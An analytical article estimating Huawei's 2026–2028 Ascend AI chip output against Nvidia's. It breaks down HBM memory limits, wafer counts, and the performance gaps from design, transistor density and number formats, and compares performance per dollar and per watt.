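Wei's speech did not name a finished chip. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* called the design hypothetical and found no evidence that it existed. In 2022 Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, presented a much smaller stack of the same kind, a chip for recommendation systems with DRAM bonded to its logic. A recommendation model makes many small reads from large tables, so it benefits from high bandwidth even on a chip with little arithmetic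 power. A large language model also needs far more memory capacity, and the DAMO chip is no evidence that bonded memory can provide it.

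## How many chips can be made

Nobody has yet built an accelerator to Wei's design, so for now China's supply of AI computing depends on how many ordinary accelerators its factories can finish. Building larger clusters does not change the total:

> total computing power = number of chips × throughput per chip

A customer who joins 384 chips instead of 72 can run a larger model, but nobody else can use those chips at the same time. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, told reporters in September 2026 that he expected China to have six or seven frontier laboratories within two years. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, he thought each would need a cluster of 200,000 chips or more, or at least 1.2 to 1.4 million chips in total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which only 320,000 will be 950DTs, the version meant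 for training.

### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Epoch AI assumes that memory limits Huawei's production, and counts in four steps:

1. It estimates how much memory Huawei gets from each source.
2. It divides that by the memory each chip uses up. A 910C holds 128 GB, but one package in five fails, so each working chip costs 160 GB. The 45 million GB left in Huawei's stockpile is therefore enough for 280,000 chips.
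3. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its FP8 throughput by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 throughput by the H100's 989 TFLOPS.
4. It multiplies by the number of chips and adds up the results.

The estimate for Chinese HBM also accounts for CXMT's gradual ramp-up in production and the five-month production lag, which together cut the 2026 figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

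The table applies the conversion to Epoch AI's chip counts, at 1,000 TFLOPS for the 950 and 780 for the 910C:

| Chip and source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C, stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| 950DT, CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT, HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
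| All Ascends | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |

The total matches Epoch AI's figure. For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each has on average 6.6 times the throughput. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's, or up to 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

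The figure for half of the Ascends in this count, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a Huawei shipping plan that Tom's Hardware reported, not from the memory calculation. Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but both numbers may come from the same company plan.

The 950's rating is also generous. The cheaper 950PR and the 96 GB 950DT appear to have 28 active cores and reach only 804 TFLOPS in FP8. If all 950s performed at that level, Huawei's total would fall to about 770,000 H100-equivalents.

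Nvidia's total depends heavily on how many Rubin chips it ships. A B300, the chip in Nvidia's GB300 racks, reaches about 4,500 TFLOPS in FP8, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. A Rubin equals about 8.4, going by Xu's comparison with Nvidia's rack. The average of 3.9 per chip implies that roughly one Nvidia chip in four is a Rubin. If all 5.9 million chips were B300s, Nvidia's total would fall to 13 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's share would rise to 6.6%.

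H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed and leave out memory, networks and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real share is lower than its share in H100-equivalents, because Huawei's CANN software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

### What Chinese HBM alone would allow

The stockpile should run out in 2026, and smuggling may be hard to expand, so Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make using only HBM from CXMT and XMC. In 2026 Huawei could make the 240,000 950DTs in the table, about 0.5% of Nvidia's output. By 2028 it could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 1%. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's.

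Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. The 2026 split is easy to check, since the B300 and Rubin both have 288 GB of memory:

> usable HBM: (5.9 million × 288 GB) ÷ (240,000 × 96 GB) ≈ 74
>
> computing power per GB: (3.9 ÷ 288) ÷ (0.505 ÷ 96) ≈ 2.6

Epoch AI's own figures are 73 and 2.7. It makes the same split for memory bandwidth:

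| Nvidia's lead over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total computing power** | about 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | 71× | 32× |

The memory gap narrows because CXMT and XMC should be making far more HBM by 2028, with better yields. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM also falls, from 52% to 44%.

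The gap in computing power per GB widens partly because of Huawei's planned Ascend 960, which Epoch AI expects to be the company's main chip in 2028. It has twice the FP8 throughput of the 96 GB 950DT but three times the memory, so its computing power per GB is a third lower. The rest of the change comes from Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, for which Epoch AI assumes 38 PFLOPS in FP4 and 256 GB of memory. The memory figure is also uncertain, since early reports put it at 1 TB and recent ones as low as 192 GB.

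Huawei could put less memory on each chip and make more chips. It would then need more logic dies, and the number of wafers SMIC can make could become the limit on production.

Huawei's output is a larger share of Nvidia's when measured in memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. A 950DT has half an H100's FP8 throughput but 1.2 times its bandwidth. The 96 GB version has slightly more bandwidth per GB than Nvidia's average 2026 chip, because its memory stacks are shorter but just as fast. Together, all 1.5 million Ascends, including those with foreign or non-HBM memory, have about as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s. That is 5.7% of Nvidia's total, compared with 3.8% for arithmetic. Bandwidth is the better guide to how much text the chips can generate, though arithmetic is more informative for training.

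The estimate of 1% or less also leaves out the 950PR, whose memory probably comes from CXMT but is not HBM. Adding 750,000 of those chips would raise Huawei's domestic output in 2026 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's. Huawei's published roadmap shows no similar memory in later generations, although a shortage could change that.

Epoch AI tested two cases more favourable to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. By 2030, Chinese manufacturers might start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The 2030 figure is very rough because it relies on guessed specifications for the Ascend 980.

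### Why other counts differ

| Source | Year | Estimate or plan |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | At most 200,000 chips |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 chips |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips |

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave Congress the lowest figure in June 2025. Three months later, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a figure four times as high. They counted everything Huawei shipped, including chips with stockpiled TSMC dies and foreign HBM. Kessler did not explain his figure, but it makes more sense as an estimate of what Chinese factories could produce without that stockpile.

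Bloomberg's figures for 2026, which the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats, count dies. The 910C and 950 each have two compute dies, so 1.6 million dies are enough for only 800,000 chips. That is much lower than Epoch AI's total, but almost the same as the 750,000 chips Epoch AI counts without the 950PR. The main disagreement is therefore over whether Huawei can make another 750,000 chips that do not need HBM.

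The number of 910Cs is also uncertain. *有钱也买不到？华为昇腾910C让大厂采购四处托关系* (佳明, 2026) reports that Huawei delivered 150,000 in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace it would deliver 600,000 in the year, as Bloomberg's sources expected, instead of Epoch AI's 430,000. The extra chips would need about 1.7 million more HBM stacks, so Huawei would need a larger stockpile or more smuggled memory than Epoch AI assumes. But the article names no source for the deliveries, and T-Head's sales suggest that Huawei's share of the stockpile was smaller than Epoch AI assumes.

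The revenue forecast in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* is hard to reconcile with 1.5 million chips. The Chinese site Huxiu reported that, according to Reuters' sources, a 950PR card cost about 60,000 yuan ($8,500) at the start of 2026. At that price, 750,000 cards would bring in $6.4 billion. Selling 430,000 910Cs at their estimated manufacturing cost of $15,000 each would add $6.5 billion. The total would exceed $12 billion without any 950DT sales. Either Huawei expected to sell fewer chips or it does not count those it installs in its own cloud as sales.

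### Huawei's own account of supply

Huawei has not published its output, but its executives have been fairly open about the shortage. At the September press session, Xu said that the supply of Ascend chips fell far short of domestic demand and that Huawei was supplying as many as it could make. He urged Huawei's suppliers to expand faster. According to another Huxiu article, Xu expects the global supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and later than that in China.

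Some of his remarks count against Epoch AI's estimate. He said that there were still fairly few 950PRs on the market, and that large deliveries of 950DT systems would begin only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If Huawei ships half of the planned 950PRs this year and no 950DTs, its total would be about 805,000 chips, no more than in 2025. That would be 530,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.3% of Nvidia's output.

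Huawei also says that customers have deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs, but this gives little help in estimating how many chips have been made. AsiaOne noted that David Wang, who announced the number, did not say how many chips the SuperPoDs contain. Even if each had 384, they would account for less than half of the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis and 佳明 report up to March 2026. The rest could be in smaller servers.

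Xu also said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, judging by the sales Huawei can track. That is plausible for legal sales. Nvidia reported that licensed H200s for China brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is fewer than 30,000 chips, each equal to one H100 in peak FP8 throughput. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's output would average about 220,000 H100-equivalents a quarter in 2026. Smuggled Nvidia chips and computing power rented abroad would narrow the difference.

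Logic dies, like memory, may be scarce. Richard Yu, the executive responsible for Huawei's phones, said on 29 September that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand and that both phones and Ascend chips needed them. Epoch AI acknowledges that its domestic figures are upper limits if logic or packaging runs short before memory does.

A rough calculation still supports its focus on memory. At the defect density assumed earlier, a wafer gives about 50 defect-free compute dies for the 950. If one package in five fails, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's count would take about 4,500 wafers a month. Even Nikkei's low estimate for the whole country is nearly 20,000 a month. But SMIC's yield on large N+3 dies could be much worse than assumed, and some of these wafers have to go to Huawei's phones and to other designers.

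### Replacing 100,000 Nvidia B300s

Suppose that a Chinese company wants the same FP8 throughput as 100,000 B300s. The table compares the fastest 950DT with the slower one that Huawei lists in its eight-chip server. It assumes 0.26 defects per cm², 143 compute dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80%:

| | 36 active cores | 28 active cores |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 throughput per chip | 1,034 TFLOPS | 804 TFLOPS |
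| Working 950DTs needed | 435,000 | 560,000 |
| Compute-die area in those chips | 348 m² | 448 m² |
| Packages to assemble | 544,000 | 700,000 |
| Compute dies needed | 1.09 million | 1.40 million |
| Usable dies per wafer | 50 | 93 |
| Logic wafers | about 22,000 | about 15,000 |
| HBM stacks | 2.2 million | 2.8 million |

The B300s contain roughly 160 m² of compute dies, so Huawei needs two to three times as much silicon. The slower version takes more chips but fewer wafers, because Huawei can use dies with a few bad cores.

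Either way, the logic from SMIC would take about a month of China's advanced output, based on Nikkei's estimate of that output. The memory would take much longer. Suppose CXMT gets 540 memory dies from a wafer and 25% of them end up in working eight-die stacks. Each wafer then supplies about 17 stacks, and the 28-core version would need about 165,000 memory wafers. CXMT would take five and a half months to make them at 30,000 wafers a month, the rate SemiAnalysis expects it to reach by the end of 2026.

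Both versions would require more 950DTs than the 320,000 in Epoch AI's count for 2026. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips a year, or 100,000 about every six days.

It would take 200,000 Huawei 950DTs to match the B300s' memory bandwidth, but about 670,000 of the fastest version to match their FP4 throughput.

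The cost is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the 435,000 faster 950DTs would cost $8.7 billion, compared with $4 billion for the B300s. But by September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) for a 950DT, which would raise the cost of the 950DTs to over $15 billion.

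## How much of the performance comes from design and packaging

It takes a little over four Ascend 950DTs to match a B300's peak speed in FP8, and nearly seven in FP4. Nvidia's better manufacturing process accounts for only part of that gap. Because peak throughput is a product, the ratio between two chips can be split into factors:

> gain in peak throughput = compute area × transistor density × number format × everything else

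"Everything else" includes clock speed, core design and the share of the die used for arithmetic. It is what remains after dividing by the other three factors, so it also contains their errors. Because the factors multiply, they are easiest to compare in doublings. A factor of 4 is two doublings, and a factor of 1.2 is about a quarter of one.

### From the Ascend 910B to the planned 970

The 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package, according to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*. The table compares each chip's best version in its shortest floating-point format, which is FP16 for the 910B and 910C and FP4 for the later chips:

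| Step | Total gain | Compute area | Density | Number format | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B to 910C | 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 910C to 950DT | 2.57 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 3.67 | 0.96 |
| 950DT to 970 (planned) | 4.0 | 3.3, including everything else | 1.2 | 1.00 | – |

Peak throughput rose fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, from the 910B of 2022 to the 950DT. Number formats with fewer bits accounted for 1.9 of those doublings and denser transistors for 0.3. Die area and all other factors together accounted for less than 0.2, because Huawei added a second die but then made both dies smaller. In 16-bit formats, the 950DT is only 37% faster than the 910B.

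The planned 970 uses a number format no shorter than the 950's, so its 1.7 doublings of performance in two years would have to come from area and design, which provided less than 0.2 in the previous four.

The split between density and everything else is uncertain. For the 950, the two factors multiply to 1.17, but the density figure is for standard cells, and nobody has published a transistor count for the finished chip. If the 950's silicon is only 10% denser than the 910C's, the factor for everything else rises from 0.96 to 1.06. An error in the estimated die area would also change the result.

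A comparison over a longer period avoids the problem because it doesn't use density. The original Ascend 910 of 2019 reached 256 TFLOPS in FP16 on a 456 mm² compute die, according to TechInsights, or 0.56 TFLOPS per mm². The fastest version that CSET found reached 320 TFLOPS, or 0.70 per mm². The 950DT reaches 0.68. Huawei's 16-bit throughput per mm² has risen by 22% at most in seven years, and possibly not at all. Huawei used some of the area for larger caches, new formats and features that make programming easier, which can raise real performance without raising this figure.

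### From Nvidia's H100 to the B200

Nvidia made its Hopper and Blackwell chips on closely related versions of TSMC's 5 nm-class process, so comparing them is a fair test of progress without a new node. In the talk *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026), Nvidia's chief scientist jokes that the company "kind of cheated" with Blackwell by selling two dies, each as large as lithography allows, as one processor.

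| Format | H100 | B200 | Total gain | Second die | Number format | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 989 TFLOPS | 2,250–2,500 TFLOPS | 2.3–2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Shortest (FP8, then FP4) | 1,979 TFLOPS | 9,000–10,000 TFLOPS | 4.5–5.1 | 2 | 2 | 1.1–1.3 |

The lower BF16 figure for the B200 is for a version limited to 1,000 W, and the higher one is for a version limited to 1,200 W. Tom's Hardware gives the same range. Nvidia often advertises 20 PFLOPS in FP4, but that figure assumes half of the weights are zero and the chip can skip them.

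The second die and the shorter number format each doubled throughput. Everything else added only 0.2 to 0.3 of a doubling, so a single Blackwell die is 14% to 26% faster than the H100 at equal precision. The earlier move from the A100 to the H100 did bring a new node, with about 1.5 times the transistor density, and throughput rose 3.2-fold on a die of about the same size. The denser process does not explain all of that gain, because Nvidia also redesigned the matrix units and raised the power limit from 400 W to 700 W. But it made room for larger matrix units and reduced the energy they needed.

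Blackwell's energy use is better evidence for what design can do. At its power limit, the H100 uses 0.71 pJ per BF16 operation. The 1,000 W B200 uses 0.44 pJ, which is 37% less, with almost the same kind of transistor. Nvidia also packed the transistors more tightly. Blackwell has 208 billion of them (Wright, 2024, *NVIDIA Blackwell architecture for AI factory*), or about 130 million per mm², compared with 98 million for the H100.

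### The gap between the Ascend 950 and the B300

The B300 uses the same class of process as the B200. TSMC's 5 nm-class cells have a gate pitch of 51 nm and a height of 210 nm, which gives 138 MTr/mm² by the same method that gives 113 for SMIC's N+3. Later versions of the process are up to 6% denser. The density factor is therefore between 1.22 and 1.29, and the table uses 1.25:

| | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
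|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 2,250 TFLOPS | 4,500 TFLOPS | 13,500 TFLOPS |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 547 TFLOPS | 1,034 TFLOPS | 2,007 TFLOPS |
| **Total gap** | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Compute area (about 1,600 and 800 mm²) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Transistor density | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Everything else | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Density is the smallest factor in every column. Nvidia's twofold lead in density begins with Rubin, not the B300. In BF16, the performance gap is fourfold. Area accounts for a factor of 2, density for about 1.3, and everything else for about 1.6. Clock speed explains a little of that last factor, since Nvidia's chips run at roughly 1.9 GHz and the 950 at an estimated 1.65 GHz, a ratio of 1.15.

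The remaining gap is larger in FP4 because Nvidia designed the B300 to run FP4 three times as fast as FP8, while most chips, including Huawei's 950, run it about twice as fast. Huawei could make the same design choice on SMIC's process if it gave up other circuits.

But the density factor understates how much manufacturing matters. Huawei probably made the 950's dies small because large ones yield poorly at SMIC, so some of the gap in area is also due to manufacturing. Defects also reduce the number of active cores, and with the 28-core version, the BF16 gap grows from 4.1 to 5.3.

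The manufacturing process also accounts for some of "everything else", because it affects how much energy each operation takes. Huawei's Atlas 350 card has a 28-core 950PR and a power limit of 600 W, or 0.75 W per mm² of compute silicon. The B300's limit is up to 1,400 W, or 0.88 W per mm². Per mm², the B300's power limit is only 17% higher, but it performs 2.6 times as many BF16 operations. Huawei could not match this by adding arithmetic units or raising the clock speed, because the chip would overheat. TSMC's transistors need less energy, and Nvidia's designs also use energy more efficiently, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

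The division of the gap between density and design is much less well established than the total gap or the area, because it's unclear how many dies the reported transistor count covers. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* puts the 910C at about 53 billion transistors. If that covers both compute dies, the density is only 40 million per mm², less than half of what the process allows. The 910C would then perform 15 BF16 TFLOPS per billion transistors, compared with 11 for the B200, and Huawei's design would look more efficient. If the count covers only one die, the 910C's figure falls to about 7.

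### Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia has long argued that most of its progress comes from design. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, split a thousandfold gain in the company's single-chip inference speed over ten years into four factors. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the list to Blackwell:

| Source of gain | K20X (2012) to H100 (2022) | K20X (2012) to B200 (2024) |
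|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | – | 2 |
| **Product** | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. Before a processor can multiply, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 pJ on an older process, while a simple multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 pJ. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices has the same overhead but does 128 operations, which take 110 pJ, so almost four fifths of the energy goes into arithmetic.

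The process factor of 2.5 looks small for a period in which Nvidia moved from a 28 nm process to a 5 nm-class one. Dally explained in his 2026 talk that he had measured it by performance per watt. Transistor density rose almost eightfold, from 13 million per mm² on the K20X (about 7.1 billion transistors on 561 mm²) to 98 million per mm² on the H100. Crediting density with a factor of 8 and the larger die with 1.45 would leave a factor of about 43 for formats, instructions and clock speed together, compared with the 200 for formats and instructions in Dally's table.

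Both calculations are reasonable. Dally's measures how much less energy an operation takes on a newer process, while the transistor count measures how many more circuits fit on the die. Nvidia could build large matrix units partly because it had so many more transistors to work with, so Dally's 2.5 is a poor estimate of how much a company would lose by having to stay on an old process.

The 2024 slides also give an efficiency gain of 1,250 times, a quarter of the gain in speed. The remaining factor of four came with higher power consumption, which Dally's list doesn't show separately.

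### Which gains can repeat

Shorter number formats account for more than three quarters of the Ascend line's performance doublings so far, but they can add little more. MXFP4, a 4-bit format, already lowers Qwen3-8B's average benchmark score by a tenth, and a 2-bit format would have only four codes instead of 16. Each reduction also saves less silicon, because the multipliers in a 4-bit unit are already tiny.

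Dally is more optimistic. He said the step after FP4 would be harder but there was still "room for a bunch of doublings" in chip performance. He expects formats well below four bits and mentioned arithmetic coding, which can store a number in less than one bit on average. Coding would save memory and bandwidth, but the chip would have to decode the numbers before multiplying them, so peak arithmetic speed would gain much less. Nvidia has also used two of the best methods for preserving accuracy already. It scales small blocks of numbers separately, and it cuts off extreme values so that the 16 four-bit codes cover the common ones more finely. Dally says cutting off extremes makes four bits almost as good as six.

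Chip designers have already achieved nearly all the gain available from complex instructions. According to Dally, instruction overhead on Nvidia's current chips is about 11% of the energy spent on arithmetic, so removing it would save only a tenth of the total. Huawei's Ascend 910 had matrix units from the start, so Huawei could not get this gain by adding them later. Huawei has also already moved I/O to separate dies, which frees space only once.

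Huawei can keep adding dies, but each one adds cost and increases power use. If doubling the number of parts lowers the packaging yield from 80% to 64%, as in the earlier example, each working package costs about 2.5 times as much for twice the throughput. Power also grows with area. The 970 may need 2,700 mm² of compute silicon, which would draw about 2,000 W at the Atlas 350's power per mm². Better cores or a lower voltage could reduce that, but a lower voltage usually means a slower clock, which requires even more silicon for the same throughput.

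Like larger clusters, packages with more dies do not increase the total supply of computing power. If SMIC can make a fixed number of good dies, putting four in each package instead of two gives Huawei half as many chips, each twice as fast. Buyers benefit only because fewer chips have to communicate over the network.

Better core designs can add to the supply by getting more performance from each wafer. Gains without a new node have been modest, at 14% to 26% per die for Blackwell. The 950 gained 17% per mm² over the 910C, but its denser process could account for all of that. SMIC's process improvements are similar in size, at about 20% for each of its next two processes. Stacking logic dies could in principle also provide repeated gains, but it uses as much silicon as placing them side by side and makes them harder to cool.

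### Performance per dollar

Prices for Ascend chips vary enough that they can change the conclusion. In March 2026, RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* put the 950PR at 50,000 to 70,000 yuan. Tom's Hardware cited 111,000 yuan for the Atlas 350, a card built around the same chip. For the 950DT, the table uses both Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 and the price of about $35,000 that Huawei was quoting by September. Epoch AI also assumed the B300's price of $40,000.

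| Chip | Price | BF16, GFLOPS per dollar | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth, MB/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, 28 cores | $8,500 | 50 | 95 | 184 | 165 |
| 950PR, 28 cores | $16,000 | 27 | 50 | 98 | 88 |
| 950DT, 36 cores | $20,000 | 27 | 52 | 100 | 200 |
| 950DT, 36 cores | $35,000 | 16 | 30 | 57 | 114 |
| B300 | $40,000 | 56 | 113 | 338 | 200 |

At its early price, the 950PR comes within about 20% of the B300's performance per dollar in BF16 and FP8. Its small dies and slow memory make it cheap but limit this value to work such as prefill. Epoch AI calculated that the 950DT matches the B300 in bandwidth per dollar at a price of $20,000, but it falls well behind at $35,000. In FP4, the B300 is ahead by a factor of 1.8 to 5.9.

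These prices don't show what the chips cost to make. Nvidia earns a very large margin on each B300, so comparing manufacturing costs would probably favour the B300 more than comparing prices does. Huawei can also charge more than it could in open competition, because Chinese companies cannot legally buy the B300.

### Performance per watt

Electricity adds little to the cost of a chip in China, but power limits how much arithmetic fits in one package. The figures use each chip's or card's power limit:

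| Chip | Power limit | BF16, TFLOPS per watt | 8-bit | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 (2019) | 310 W | 0.83 | 1.65 (INT8) | – |
| Atlas 350 with 950PR (2026) | 600 W | 0.71 | 1.34 (FP8) | 2.6 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.41 | 2.83 (FP8) | – |
| B300 (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.61 | 3.2 (FP8) | 9.6 |

On these figures, Huawei's 2026 card is no more efficient than its 2019 chip at equal precision. The comparison somewhat understates the new card's efficiency because its power limit covers a whole board and 3.5 times as much memory. Its cores are also easier to keep busy, so it may do more useful work per watt. Still, a large efficiency gain should be visible despite these differences. The B300 is 2.3 times as efficient as the Atlas 350 in BF16 and 3.7 times in FP4.

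The comparison is less favorable to Huawei for complete systems. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* page lists a cabinet of 64 950DTs at about 100 kW and 31.1 PFLOPS in BF16, or 3.2 pJ per operation. The CloudMatrix 384, which uses older 910Cs, needs 1.86 pJ, and Nvidia's GB200 rack needs 0.81 pJ. The cabinet's throughput matches that of 32-core 950DTs, so switched-off cores reduce its efficiency somewhat. The 100 kW may also be a maximum, and it includes 16 server processors and their memory. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server*, an air-cooled machine with eight 28-core 950DTs, needs 4.3 pJ per operation at maximum power. FP8 nearly halves the energy per operation in both 950DT systems, but the cabinet then only roughly matches the CloudMatrix in BF16.

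### Whether design and packaging are enough

Huawei argues that design can replace new nodes for many years. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC and reported that Huawei plans to narrow that gap by stacking logic. Nvidia's account of its own history gives the argument some support. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia blog post about Dally's 2023 talk, describes a shift from relying on smaller transistors to inventing new ingredients for each chip. Dally said in 2026 that Nvidia sees diminishing returns from new processes and gains more from architecture.

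The step from Hopper to Blackwell shows that design and packaging can improve performance for a generation. Nvidia raised peak speed four- to fivefold on almost the same node and cut the energy per operation by more than a third. Huawei's fivefold gain from the 910B to the 950DT suggests the same. But both companies relied on shorter number formats and a second die. Huawei can add more dies for the 960 and 970, so two further generations are plausible if its partners can assemble the packages. After that, it would need even larger packages or stacked logic.

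Epoch AI argues that these gains add to those from a better node, so a company with access to both will pull ahead. Nvidia's Rubin is a good test. According to SemiAnalysis, it has two compute dies of the maximum size, as Blackwell does, but on TSMC's 3 nm-class process, with I/O moved to separate dies. SemiAnalysis gives it 50 PFLOPS in FP4, while Epoch AI's later estimate uses 35:

> 35 PFLOPS: 2.6 times the B300 = 1.6 (density) × 1.6 (everything else)
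>
> 50 PFLOPS: 3.7 times the B300 = 1.6 (density) × 2.3 (everything else)

Nvidia thus gained at least as much from design as from density in one generation, without using a shorter number format or adding compute dies. Huawei plans to double its speed from the 950 to the 960. Nvidia's FP4 lead would then grow from 6.7 times (B300 against the 950) to between 8.8 and 12.5 times (Rubin against the 960). Epoch AI's figure for 2027 is 17.5 times, which matches Rubin's 35 PFLOPS divided by the 950's 2. That figure is too high for most of the year if the 960DT arrives in the first quarter as planned.

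Judging by these cases, Epoch AI's argument predicts the gap better than Huawei's does, but Huawei is right that its chips can keep improving. Epoch AI's forecast rests on more than density, because a mature process also gives Nvidia large dies that yield well and transistors that use less energy, and both make it easier to benefit from good design. In an earlier article, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI judged that China was closing the gap in chip specifications but was held back by volume manufacturing and software. Since then, Nvidia's chips have improved faster than China's, so the gap in specifications is now an obstacle too.

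### Why China is an imperfect natural experiment

Huawei is an imperfect test of what a good design team can do without new nodes, because the 910C, its main success in packaging, relied heavily on dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. When Huawei moved towards SMIC's dies for the 950, it reduced the compute area by 40%. Packaging may be harder with Chinese parts alone than it was for the 910C.

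Huawei also benefits from Nvidia's experience. In 2021, Nvidia researchers published their method for giving small groups of numbers their own scale, and current 4-bit formats, including Huawei's, use the same idea. People with knowledge of the plans told Reuters (2026) that Chinese technology companies intended to use the 950PR more widely, partly because it was more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei can also learn from Nvidia's failures, such as an attempt to exploit zeros that Dally described as almost exactly the wrong approach. But Huawei has also done original work. It developed HiF8 and UnifiedBus itself, and it announced the Ascend 910 before Nvidia announced the A100.

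State support hides some of the cost of low yields and extra patterning steps. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) links Huawei's progress to China's self-reliance plan and to state-backed partnerships. National priorities also influence who gets SMIC's wafers. A private company that had to pay the full cost itself might have stopped much earlier.

Customers pay for much of the rest because they have few alternatives. Before DeepSeek released V4, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of new Huawei chips, and the 950PR's price rose 20% within weeks, according to The Information. Reuters reported another rush of orders after the release. At the higher prices in the table, the 950DT would be hard to sell to anyone who could freely buy a B300.

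All these conditions make design and packaging look more effective than they would be elsewhere. The controls on memory have the opposite effect. Huawei lost access to the latest HBM as well as EUV lithography and TSMC, and had to design half of its 2026 chips around slower memory. A company that lacked only the newest transistors could buy HBM3E and have an experienced foreign firm assemble its packages, so it would probably do better than Huawei has.
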